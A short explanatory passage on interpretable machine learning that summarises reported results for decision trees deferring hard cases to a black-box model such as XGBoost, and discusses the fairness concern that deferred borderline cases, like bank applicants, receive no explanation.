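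Over the 17 datasets that Heile and colleagues list, the averages are 86.1%, 87.5% and 87.9%, so deferring at most a quarter of the cases closes about four fifths of the gap. With roughly 40% of cases deferred, the method came within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets they tested. The paths also stayed short, with cases going through an average of at most 7.5 splits even on the hardest dataset when half the cases could be deferred.

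People whose cases the tree defers to the black box are told only that their cases were deferred. These cases are also likely to be the difficult ones. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on deferred cases could be more than ten times the trees' error rate on the rest. At a bank, the deferred cases might be the borderline applicants, who have the most reason to want an explanation. The bank could replace the black box with a readable model such as an EBM and accept any loss of accuracy.
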